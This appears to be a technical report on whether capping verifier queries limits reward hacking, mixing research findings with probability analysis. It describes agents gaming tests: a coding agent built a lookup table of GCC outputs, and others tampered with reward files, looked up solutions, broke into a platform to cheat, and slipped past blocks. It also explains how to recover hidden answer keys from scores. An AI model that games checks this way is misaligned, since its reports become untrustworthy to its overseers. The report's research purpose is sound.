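# Limiting verifier queries as a defense against reward hacking by search

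## What is a verifier query, and how does search find reward hacks?

AI systems that write code, prove theorems or steer robots often submit their outputs to an automated check, called a *verifier*, which returns a pass, a fail or a score. The system then tries again. A verifier may be a suite of software tests, a scoring formula, a reward model (a neural network that predicts how people would rate an output) or a second AI acting as judge. A *verifier query* is one submission and the result it gets back. Most verifiers accept some outputs that fail the task they are meant to check, and a system that can submit many times has many chances to find one. Limiting queries is an obvious defense, but whether it works depends a good deal on how the system arrives at the bad outputs.

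*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and visible tests to run while it works. A second set of tests, which the agent never sees, combines the same features in more realistic ways. One task, writing a compiler that translates C source code into machine instructions, has 46 visible tests and 299 hidden ones.

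Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked on the compiler under AIDE, an outer program that keeps a tree of candidate solutions, picks a promising one and has the agent debug or improve it. At one point the tree held a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, the agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting "compiler" computes a short fingerprint of the source code it receives, looks the fingerprint up in the table, and emits code that prints the stored output. AIDE selected this version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones.

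AIDE selects programs by visible score, so it did not have to malfunction to discard a half-working compiler and keep a useless table. Once the agent had written the table, its score of 97 beat the compiler's 53. If the run had ended before the table appeared, the user would presumably have received the half-working compiler, which is the argument for limiting queries. The argument against a limit is that an honest agent would have needed those same extra steps to get from 43% to something usable.

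### What counts as a hack

An *accepted error*, or hack, is an output that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. *Reward hacking* means gaining verifier reward through accepted errors, whether deliberately or not. Similarly, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, holds that violating the evaluator's intent spoils the measurement in a test of an AI model, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

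That wide definition matters because most accepted errors are very different from the lookup table. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent building a database wrote separate pieces of code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering rows. Each piece passed its own test, but they failed when a single query needed all of them. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It is hard to say how much of this is reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, but an agent that can't build a coherent database would also leave a gap. Limiting feedback might make agents tailor their code less to the visible tests, but it can't give them a skill they lack.

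Close human supervision does not remove the problem either. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude, Anthropic's model, had developed under continuous human guidance against an established suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible SpecBench tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the shortfall came from invalid programs, which the compiler translated without reporting errors. The suite used during development contained only valid programs.

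Could the verifier's own answers give a hack away? Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, set the question up with two quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. Then

- correct outputs have probability *p*(1 − *q*),
- hacks have probability *pq*,
- the expected reward is *p*, whatever *q* may be.

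Suppose the acceptance rate *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while *q*, the share of accepted outputs that are hacks, rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The reward rises by more than half, but the probability of a correct output falls from 0.45 to 0.40. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of the training run (prompts, outputs, verdicts) is statistically the same whether or not any accepted outputs are hacks, so no monitor that uses this record alone can detect them. The proof assumes that the verifier is fixed and never rejects a correct answer, and that the monitor has no outside knowledge of what correct work looks like. A programmer who opened the 2,900-line table would spot the problem in a minute, using knowledge that isn't in the verdicts, which are all that a search loop has when it ranks candidates by score.

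Proof checkers are an exception because they accept a mathematical proof only if it is valid. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call these "oracle" verifiers in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. If the formal statement matches what the user meant, search has no wrongly accepted proofs to find, and limiting queries would only waste a good checker. Unit tests and AI judges, however, can accept wrong answers. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), a Chinese AI developer, treats every verifier for coding agents as a stand-in for what the user wants and expects the gap between the two to grow during training.

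### How search spends queries

Here, *search* means any process that produces many candidates and uses verifier answers to choose or improve them. A *query budget* is the number of verifier queries allowed for a task, an agent or a training run.

The simplest search is sampling. In *best-of-N*, a model draws N candidates independently, scores them with N verifier queries, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain the danger with the winner's curse. In an auction, the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins, and that estimate is likely to be too high. Similarly, a candidate can get the top score because it is good or because the verifier overrates it, and drawing more candidates raises the chance that a badly overrated one wins.

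*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in simulated robots. A control model proposes N short sequences of movements, a physics simulator predicts where each would lead and scores it for progress and safety, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. Khattar and colleagues put deliberate errors into the scoring simulator, then scored the chosen movements again in a clean copy. In a task with a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the flawed score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the clean score fell from 0.004 to just below zero. In another task, handing over a soda, completion fell from 50% to 10%. These two tasks were picked to show the effect, and each figure comes from ten runs. Over all 60 task settings, going from 1 candidate to 75 still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed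 simulators, against 49.8% with a perfect one. Search with the flawed simulators therefore gave about half the average improvement of search with a perfect one, and made results much worse on some tasks.

In refinement, the agent keeps a candidate, reads the verifier's answer, changes something and submits again. Each new submission is an *adaptive query*, one that depends on earlier answers, so the agent can use those answers to guide its next change as well as to pick the best candidate. SpecBench compares three refinement strategies. Linear revises one candidate repeatedly and returns the last version, Autoresearch also follows a single chain but keeps the best-scoring version so far, and AIDE explores multiple branches. Longer runs did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores for any of the three.

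Queries in refinement can be hard to count. SpecBench sets a budget of N steps, but the agent can work for up to ten minutes within each step (twenty for compilers) with access to the visible tests, so a single step may include many queries. *VeRO* (2026), a test harness in which one AI agent improves another, defines its budget as the number of evaluation runs, each over a full set of examples. A query budget also has to be enforced in software. *VeRO* reports that when restrictions existed only in the instructions, one agent printed test samples while "checking dataset structure", and another reasoned that a repeat evaluation was "shared" and therefore within the rules.

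Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Each graded attempt counts as one verifier query. Unlike sampling and refinement, which produce a single output, reinforcement learning changes the model.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a reward hack. The model sees descriptions of some trains, learns which of them go east, and must state a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing which trains go east. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model, identical except for the verifier. With the weak verifier, list-like answers appeared partway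 through training and kept increasing. The other copy's verifier renamed the trains before checking, so that a list of names would fail and a real rule would still pass. For that copy, the gap between scores with and without renaming stayed near zero. The experiment did not limit queries. Fixing the verifier is clearly better than limiting queries when the fix is this easy, so query limits matter mostly when no such fix is available.

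Helff and colleagues also tested finished models, asking for one answer per task with no verifier feedback. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave no list-like answers at its low setting for reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. A query budget at that stage would have prevented none of them. All the models that gave such answers had gone through reinforcement learning against verifiers, and the comparison models without that training gave none. This suggests that the models had already learned the hack through verifier queries during training, though OpenAI's training is not open to inspection.

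### Limiting the answers

A developer who cannot fix the verifier can still restrict what it returns. The developer can cap submissions so that the agent gets fewer answers. Scores can be made noisier by adding random error, or coarser by reporting only pass or fail instead of a percentage. The developer can also hide the verdicts or the criteria behind them. A *held-out test* hides both, since the agent neither sees the test nor gets feedback from it while working.

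Which of these limits works depends on the hack. To build the lookup table, the agent needed the test programs and a copy of GCC. Zhao and colleagues don't suggest that it also needed verdicts, so a cap of one submission would not have stopped the table from scoring 97%. Rounding scores to the nearest ten would not have helped either, because the table's score would have rounded to 100, which is still higher than 50. Keeping the test programs private would have made the table impossible to write. For a hack that an agent can find only by trial and error, capping submissions or rounding scores could easily work better than keeping the tests private.

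All of these limits can also hinder *honest refinement*, the use of verifier feedback to get better at the intended task, because it depends on the same answers from the verifier. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, let agents run public tests on many of the steps and graded most of the work on hidden tests. One agent wrote a page-layout engine that passed every public test yet got the sizes of "floating" page elements wrong. The public tests covered that feature twice, and the hidden tests covered it 22 times. The hidden tests caught the mistake but gave the agent no feedback it could have used to fix it.

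More feedback can reduce reward hacking on one task and increase it on another. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points.

### Tampering is a separate problem

Everything so far concerns outputs that a working verifier wrongly accepts, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls "reward gaming". An agent can also pass by interfering with the verifier, which the paper calls "reward tampering". The paper notes that gaming may need a more accurate reward, while tampering may need more secure software and hardware.

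Zeng and colleagues attacked their own verifiers to find such holes before any agent did. In one task, a background process overwrote the reward file with a 1. In another, a planted copy of the test-running code reported every test as passing. Both attacks passed their steps, and neither required trial and error against the verdicts, so no query budget above zero would have stopped them. The fixes were to send the score through a channel the agent cannot write to and to make sure the genuine test runner loads first, both ordinary computer security measures.

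A query limit also can't stop a model from looking up the answer. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the logs of NIST's own tests and found that models had looked up walkthroughs of security puzzles on the web. On one benchmark, at least 0.3% of the logs contained successful solutions obtained this way. The remedy is to control network access.

A limit on queries might make tampering more attractive. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents often escalate when someone closes an easier route. After the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. Neither case involved a cap on verifier queries,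 so they are weak evidence about the effects of a cap. They are decent evidence that developers need to secure the grader before limiting queries, because an agent that can write its own score doesn't need to query the verifier again.

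## How fast do hacks accumulate when tries are independent?

When a model searches by sampling, earlier verdicts have no effect on later tries. Let *p* be the probability that a single try produces an accepted hack. (In the previous section *p* was the verifier's whole acceptance rate. Here it covers hacks only.) One try avoids a hack with probability 1 − *p*, and N independent tries all avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)^N. The chance of at least one hack is therefore

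1 − (1 − *p*)^N.

With *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one hack is 1% at 10 tries, 9.5% at 100 and 63% at 1,000. When N is well below 1/*p*, the chance is close to N × *p*, so halving the number of tries roughly halves the risk. A cap far above 1/*p* barely helps. Cutting 10,000 tries to 5,000 lowers the chance of a hack only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

Developers rarely know *p*. Suppose a developer reads 1,000 tries and finds no hacks. The true rate could still be as high as 0.003, since at that rate 1,000 tries would contain no hacks about 5% of the time. At 0.003, an agent with only 100 tries has a 26% chance of finding a hack.

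### When some tasks are much easier to hack

A single value of *p* can't describe a collection of tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench tasks as on HCAST tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. METR suggests that the two sets differ because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and ran in different software.

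The Beta distribution, a family of probability curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, is a convenient model for this kind of spread. Near zero, its density is proportional to *p*^(α − 1), where a smaller α means more tasks on which hacks are possible but very rare. Averaging (1 − *p*)^N over this distribution gives the share of tasks that remain unhacked, which falls in proportion to N^(−α) once N is large. This power-law decline is much slower than the exponential decline on any single task.

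For example, if the average *p* is still 0.001 but *p* varies between tasks with α = 0.5, the agent finds a hack on 8.7% of tasks after 100 tries, about the same as when every task has the same *p*. After 1,000 tries, it has hacked 42% of tasks instead of 63%, and after 10,000, 78% instead of nearly 100%. From there, it needs four times as many tries to halve the number of unhacked tasks. Progress slows because the agent finds the easy hacks early, which leaves the tasks where hacks are hardest to find.

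Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that this kind of heavy pile-up near zero is sufficient for a power law and, under mild conditions, necessary too. This explains why, when language models get many tries at a set of math problems, the average failure rate falls as a power law even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. The same pattern appears in jailbreaking, where an attacker sends many variations of a harmful request until a model complies. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers got through on every prompt within their budget, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the decline, and their average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

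Jailbreaking is a decent analogy for reward hacking, since both involve repeated tries at getting past an imperfect barrier, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure reward hacks. If hacks do follow the same pattern, more tries will always produce some new hacks, so even a generous cap prevents some. A developer who used the average *p* from a short trial in the simple formula would also overestimate how many tasks get hacked in a long run.

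### Stopping at the first acceptance

So far, we have assumed that the agent can only hack or fail. In practice it might also solve the task, and most agents stop once the verifier accepts an output. On each try, let *g* be the probability that the agent produces a genuine solution that the verifier accepts, and *h* the probability that it produces a hack that the verifier accepts. Otherwise the verifier rejects the output and the agent tries again.

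The agent ends up with a hack on try *r* if the first *r* − 1 tries all fail and try *r* is a hack. That has probability (1 − *g* − *h*)^(*r* − 1) × *h*. Adding this up over tries 1 to N gives

P(the agent returns a hack) = *h*/(*g* + *h*) × [1 − (1 − *g* − *h*)^N].

The part in square brackets is just the probability that the verifier accepts anything within N tries. Divide by it, and the probability that an accepted output is a hack is

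*h*/(*g* + *h*),

which does not depend on N at all. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives this proof for a fixed verifier and a capped number of attempts, and *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gets the same ratio for an agent that retries until something passes.

If *g* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.001, about 0.5% of accepted outputs are hacks, whether the agent gets one try or a thousand. A cap reduces the number of hacks only by reducing the number of accepted outputs of any kind, so it prevents 200 genuine solutions for every hack it prevents. This is a bad trade unless hacks are extremely harmful.

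When *g* = 0, by contrast, every accepted output is a hack, and the chance of getting one is 1 − (1 − *h*)^N, which grows with every extra try. A cap doesn't lose any real solutions, because the agent can't find any. This is why a cap on independent tries helps mainly on tasks that the agent cannot solve.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that letting the agent continue after the first acceptance, then choosing at random among everything the verifier accepted, does not make the chosen output more likely to be correct. In simulations based on competitive programming problems, stopping at the first acceptance succeeded as often as using the full budget, and used 5–25% less of it.

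So on a task that the agent can sometimes solve, reducing the share of hacks requires changing *h*/*g*, by changing either the model or the verifier. Asking more judges may not lower that ratio. Iyengar compared one call to an AI judge, picked at random from eight, with a majority vote over nine such calls. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right ones by 7%. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right ones by less than 3%. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly repeated the same mistake.

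Changing the model affects both numbers. On a set of short Python problems called HumanEval, Iyengar found that only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the basic tests, against 31% of those by GPT-4o. A developer therefore can't measure a verifier's error rate with one model and assume that it holds for the next. Strong models still write far fewer wrong programs, and Stroebl and colleagues found that a smaller share of the strong models' accepted programs were wrong.

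### A mixture of solvable and unsolvable tasks

A developer usually doesn't know in advance which tasks an agent can solve. Suppose the agent can solve 90% of tasks, with *g* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.001 as above. It can't solve the other 10%, so *g* = 0 for those, and they are easier to hack, with *h* = 0.01. The agent stops at the first acceptance or after N tries.

| Cap on tries (N) | Tasks genuinely solved | Tasks ending in a hack | Hacks as a share of accepted outputs |
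|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 80.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 89.4% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 89.6% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| 300 | 89.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The share of hacks now rises with N, even though it is constant within each type of task. By try 30 the agent has finished almost all the solvable tasks, so almost all the tasks still running are unsolvable. Of the outputs the verifier accepts between tries 31 and 100, 97% are hacks. An output accepted after many failures is therefore much more likely to be a hack than one accepted on the second try, although the verifier returns the same "pass" for both.

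How strict a cap should be depends on how much harm a hack does compared with a missed solution, which a later section covers. The example also favors caps because the gap between the two types of task is large, so there is a range of N where the cap blocks hacks and loses very few honest solutions. If many tasks had *g* = 0.01, a cap of 30 would lose many real solutions.

Some real tasks seem to be divided like this. In Iyengar's data, the model Llama-3-8B solves a math problem on 27% of tries on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

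Stroebl and colleagues tested the effect on hacks directly by drawing 200 programs per HumanEval task, using the basic tests as the verifier, and checking the accepted programs against a much larger set of tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the cap on tries. The tasks fell into an easy group that models solved within a few tries and a hard group where wrong programs were more likely to pass. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best cap was five tries or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computing. With a high enough penalty, the best cap was zero.

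These models are from 2023 and 2024, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to current agents. The effect also varied by model. As the cap rose, the share of wrong programs climbed steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in math. It sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed, and human experts then rechecked a sample of the accepted answers. Accepted answers were wrong more often on problems that had needed more attempts. AI judges given the same job underestimated how often the answers were wrong. The experiment only went up to eight attempts, so this effect can appear long before an agent has made hundreds of attempts.

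### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N with a scored verifier works differently, because it picks the highest-scoring of N outputs instead of stopping at the first acceptable one. As N grows, the selected output tends to have a higher score, so the result depends on how reliable the verifier is at very high scores.

Choosing the answer with the highest verifier score can be more or less reliable than using an AI judge. On MATH-500, Iyengar reports that the answer scored highest by a combination of verifiers was correct 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for accept-or-reject verdicts from AI judges. On GPQA, the same method was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

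In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early attempt to measure how quality changes with N. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used a small model's scores to select answers in best-of-N, and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

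They expressed the strength of selection as a KL divergence, which measures how far the selected outputs have moved from what the model would ordinarily write. For best-of-N it has an exact formula, with a natural logarithm:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This is 0 for a single candidate, about 6 for 1,000 candidates and about 10 for 60,000. Writing *d* for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed

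true reward = *d*(α − β*d*).

α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly that rise slows and reverses (neither is related to the Beta distribution above). The reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β, where KL is four times its value at the peak. The formula was chosen using data up to 1,000 candidates and then tested on a run with 60,000.

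Since KL grows only with the logarithm of N, the decline past the peak is very slow. If the peak is at 100 candidates, then under the formula 1,000 candidates would still give 92% of the maximum improvement, and it would take about 5 million to lose all of it. If this curve were typical, a cap on best-of-N would need to be roughly right, but an error of a factor of two would matter little.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mostly to answers that are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in training, for instance, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Under simple assumptions, random noise in the scores would only make the true reward rise more slowly than the verifier's score, not fall. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models, from the GPT-3 series, were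 too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Where the peak is, and whether there is one

Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the *hacking threshold*, the value of N beyond which true quality falls while the verifier's score continues to rise. Not every verifier has one, since true quality can also improve steadily, get worse from the start, or fall first and recover later. A developer can't find the threshold from the verifier's scores alone and also needs some true quality scores, from people or a more expensive judge.

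Even an almost entirely accurate verifier can have a threshold. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the verifier exactly right except among its top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. As N increased, true quality rose and then fell.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain this by ranking all of a model's possible answers from lowest to highest score and asking how good the answers are at each rank. With N candidates, best-of-N draws mainly from the top 1/N of this ranking. At N = 64, about half of its choices come from the top 1%. A flaw limited to the top 0.1% has little effect until N approaches 1,000.

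Khalaf and colleagues state that true quality can change direction at most once as N grows, which seems too strong. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker claim that it can change direction no more often than quality does along the verifier's ranking. For example, a verifier might rank answers so that the bottom 10% are all wrong, the next 80% are all right, the next 9.9% are right half the time, and the top 0.1% are all right. The top-ranked answer is then right 85% of the time with one candidate, 90% with two, 53% with fifty, and 99.7% with 5,000. A developer who tested this verifier with up to 50 candidates would cap the search at two and never discover that much more search would have fixed the problem.

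So true quality keeps rising with N as long as higher-scoring answers are never worse on average than lower-scoring ones. Gui and colleagues work out when this happens if the score is the true quality plus a random error:

- If the errors follow a bell curve, quality keeps rising toward the best possible.
- If large errors are more common, as in the Laplace distribution, quality rises and then levels off.
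- If huge errors are common enough, as in the Student's *t* distribution, a very high score mostly indicates a huge error, and quality eventually falls back to that of a random pick.

All three cases assume that errors are unrelated to quality. If errors are largest on bad answers, even bell-curve errors can make best-of-N worse than choosing at random. This is worrying for reward hacking because a hack is by definition a bad answer with a large error in its favor.

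### How often best-of-N gets worse

Gui and colleagues also evaluated 13 real reward models on five kinds of test, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-ranked eighth of the answers was no worse than average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. One reward model did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points by 32 candidates. Three others did best with one candidate, so any selection made the results worse, by 8 to 17 points at 32 candidates.

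They then set a cap for each combination using half of the data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the caps improved accuracy by 0.9 points on average over all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points on the six bad ones. A low cap on every combination would have lost real improvements on most of the others.

These figures could easily understate the problem, since 32 answers per prompt are too few to show much about the top 1% of the ranking. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested up to 512 candidates with a small Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, far more steeply than the gentle decline in the 2022 formula.

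As an alternative to limiting N, Yu and colleagues trained a small network to recognize typical answers and subtracted a penalty from the scores of atypical ones. GSM8K accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 candidates. This is better than any cap on N could have achieved with the original scores.

The robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues fall in between. In one group of tasks testing safety around people, the scoring simulator exaggerated how strongly the robot's arm responds to commands. Safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. But each figure comes from 50 runs, so the drop is six safe completions, and Khattar and colleagues picked this group because it showed the effect. Across all 60 task settings, safe completion still rose slightly between 1 candidate and 75, and violations fell from 10.3%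 to 9.1%. With a perfect simulator, violations fell to 4.5%.

In a separate analysis, they restricted the robot to movements that the flawed simulator predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe decisions still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No rule that relies on the same simulator's predictions could have filtered out these decisions.

### When one hack leads to the next

All the formulas in this section assume that a hack on one try has no effect on the next. That is reasonable for sampling, but an agent with a memory can reuse what it finds. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games in a row of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with memory of earlier games and the solution hidden where they could find it. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they discovered the hidden solution. Once a model had used it, it almost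 always did so again.

If *p* were constant, ten games would give the agent ten separate chances to hack. Here, the chance was low until the agent first discovered the hack and close to 100% afterwards. A cap that ends the run before the discovery could therefore prevent nearly all the hacks, while one that ends it a few games later only reduces how often the agent repeats the hack. The independent-tries formula might still roughly predict how long the first discovery takes, provided the agent isn't learning anything useful from its failures.

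## How much can an agent learn from each verdict?

An agent that remembers earlier verdicts can use them to choose its next submission, so the formulas for independent tries no longer apply. Counting the answers the agent might receive still gives a limit on what these adaptive queries can achieve.

Take an agent with a fixed strategy, so that the answers so far settle what it submits next. After one pass-or-fail answer it can be in two situations, after two answers in four, and after *k* answers in at most 2^*k*. Each situation leads to one final output, so anyone who knew the strategy could list all the possible final outputs before the run began. Let *p* be the highest chance of success for any single output chosen blindly, before any answers arrive. The agent can only succeed if one of the listed outputs is a hit, so

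P(hit) ≤ 2^*k* × *p*.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove this bound in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* for analysts who repeatedly consult the same dataset, where a "hit" is a conclusion that fits the data by luck. The bound also covers agents that make random choices, because it holds for every possible outcome of those choices.

In many searches, however, the verifier rejects everything until the agent succeeds. The agent sees only rejections before a success, so its first *k* submissions are in effect a list written in advance. The bound falls to *k* × *p*, about the same as for independent tries. Remembering the rejections helps only by preventing repeats.

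The two bounds are very different. Suppose *p* is one in a million. With ten informative answers, the success rate can be at most 0.1%. With twenty, the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. But if the twenty tries return only rejections before a success, the success rate can be at most 0.002%.

Dwork and colleagues also cover the cases in between. If at most two of twenty answers are passes, there are 211 possible sequences instead of about a million, and the limit is 0.02%. The limit depends on how many different sequences of answers the agent could have received, and a long run of identical verdicts adds very little to that number.

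### What it takes to reach the ceiling

Both bounds are upper limits, and an agent can fall far short of them. How close it gets depends on the questions it can ask, as in a game where a player tries to identify a number between one and a million. If the player can ask questions like "is it above 500,000?", each answer halves the possibilities. Ten answers leave about a thousand numbers, so a guess is right 0.1% of the time, and twenty answers identify the number. If the player can only ask questions like "is it 372,118?", each "no" rules out one number, and twenty guesses succeed 0.002% of the time.

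So the agent needs questions whose answers it can't predict, ideally with a 50% chance of each answer. A verdict gives one bit of information on average when both outcomes are equally likely, but only about 0.00002 bits when the chance of "accepted" is one in a million. The agent also needs a verifier that reacts to part of a hack, since otherwise no submission can work like the question "is it above 500,000?". Finally, the agent has to find a submission that splits the remaining possibilities, which may be hard even when one exists.

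A single overall verdict on a difficult task usually gives an agent little information, like the answer to "Is it 372,118?" in a number-guessing game. A report on each test is more like the answer to "Is it higher or lower?", because the agent can satisfy the tests one at a time.

The bounds also depend on *p*, the probability that the agent's best blind guess succeeds. This can be much higher than the average hack rate a developer would measure by sampling, since an agent may know exactly where a verifier is weak. For the lookup table of compiler outputs, which the agent could build without any verdicts, *p* was close to 1. Counting answers gives useful protection only against hacks that the agent can't work out for itself.

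### What a numeric score adds

Accuracy on a test with *n* items can take *n* + 1 values, from none right to all right, so one score carries up to log₂(*n* + 1) bits. With 1,000 items, that is almost 10 bits, so two scores are enough to make the bound for a one-in-a-million hack useless.

For a suite of 46 tests, as in SpecBench's compiler task, and *p* = one in a million, the counting bound gives the following limits.

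| What the verifier returns | Most bits per answer | Answers before the bound reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| "Rejected" every time until a success | close to 0 | 1,000,000 |
| One pass or fail, either of them possible each time | 1 | 20 |
| The number of tests passed | 5.6 | 4 |
| A pass or fail for each test | 46 | 1 |

The last row shows only that counting alone can no longer rule out an agent finding the hack after one report. Tests also tend to pass or fail together, so a real report carries much less than 46 bits. Error messages add information too, and 100 characters of text could in principle carry more than 600 bits. Capping the number of submissions therefore does little to limit the agent's information if each submission returns a full error log.

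Scores with many decimal places can reveal even more than a count of right answers. Many machine learning tests use a loss function, which penalizes a model according to how confident it was in wrong answers. An agent can choose a different confidence for each item so that every possible set of correct answers produces a different total. Similarly, if a purse holds at most one coin each of 1, 2, 4 and 8 cents, the total shows which coins are in it. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) shows that this works for a large class of common loss functions, even when the scores contain some noise. How many labels an agent can recover from one query depends on the precision of the score.

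### Recovering the answer key

An agent can recover the whole answer key to a test with 1,000 yes-or-no items in about 1,000 queries, even if the test reports only the number of correct answers. The agent first submits "yes" for every item and notes the score. It then changes the first answer to "no" and submits again. If the score rises by one, the right answer is "no", and if it falls by one, the right answer is "yes". The agent repeats this for each remaining item.

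If the agent flips one bit of its guess per query, it knows beforehand that the score will move by exactly one, so it learns only one bit from a score that could carry about ten. The minimum for recovering the 1,000-bit key by any method is 1,000/log₂(1,001), or about 100 queries.

In a smaller test, an agent can learn the answers to four yes-or-no questions from only three queries. Suppose blanks score nothing. The agent answers "yes" to questions 1, 2 and 4, then to 1, 3 and 4, then to 2, 3 and 4, leaving the other question blank each time. The sum of the three scores counts question 4 three times and each of the others twice, so it is odd exactly when the correct answer to question 4 is "yes". Subtracting question 4's contribution from each score gives the number of correct "yes" answers in each pair of the other three questions, which determines all three.

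Mathematicians have studied this puzzle since 1960, as a problem about finding counterfeit coins with a scale and as a two-color version of the board game Mastermind. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (Martinsson and Su, 2020) reviews the results. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that about 2*n*/log₂ *n* random queries almost always determine the whole key, or about 200 queries for 1,000 items. The queries can all be chosen in advance, and nobody knows whether adapting each one to earlier answers would improve on the leading factor of 2.

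Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point to a computationally efficient method for recovering yes-or-no labels from scores, with a number of queries within a constant factor of the information floor. The difficulty of the computation is therefore a weak defense for such tests, and a cap of several hundred queries on a test with 1,000 yes-or-no items would be too high if the agent received exact scores. Some agents have recovered hidden labels in practice, as a later section describes.

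### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

An agent doesn't need the whole answer key to get an inflated score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack on the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions:

1. Submit *k* sets of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

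The attack works because the kept sets are slightly better than chance on this particular test. With *n* items, a random set's score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. Sets that score above 50% do so by about 0.4/√*n* on average, so each kept set is right on any given item with probability of about 0.5 + 0.4/√*n*.

The vote then amplifies this small advantage. About *k*/2 sets take part. On each item, the expected lead of the right answer grows in proportion to the number of votes, while the random variation grows only with its square root. Measured in standard deviations, the lead is therefore about 0.8 × √(*k*/2*n*). For a small lead, the chance that the majority is right rises in proportion, which gives

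accuracy on the test ≈ 0.5 + 0.22 × √(*k*/*n*).

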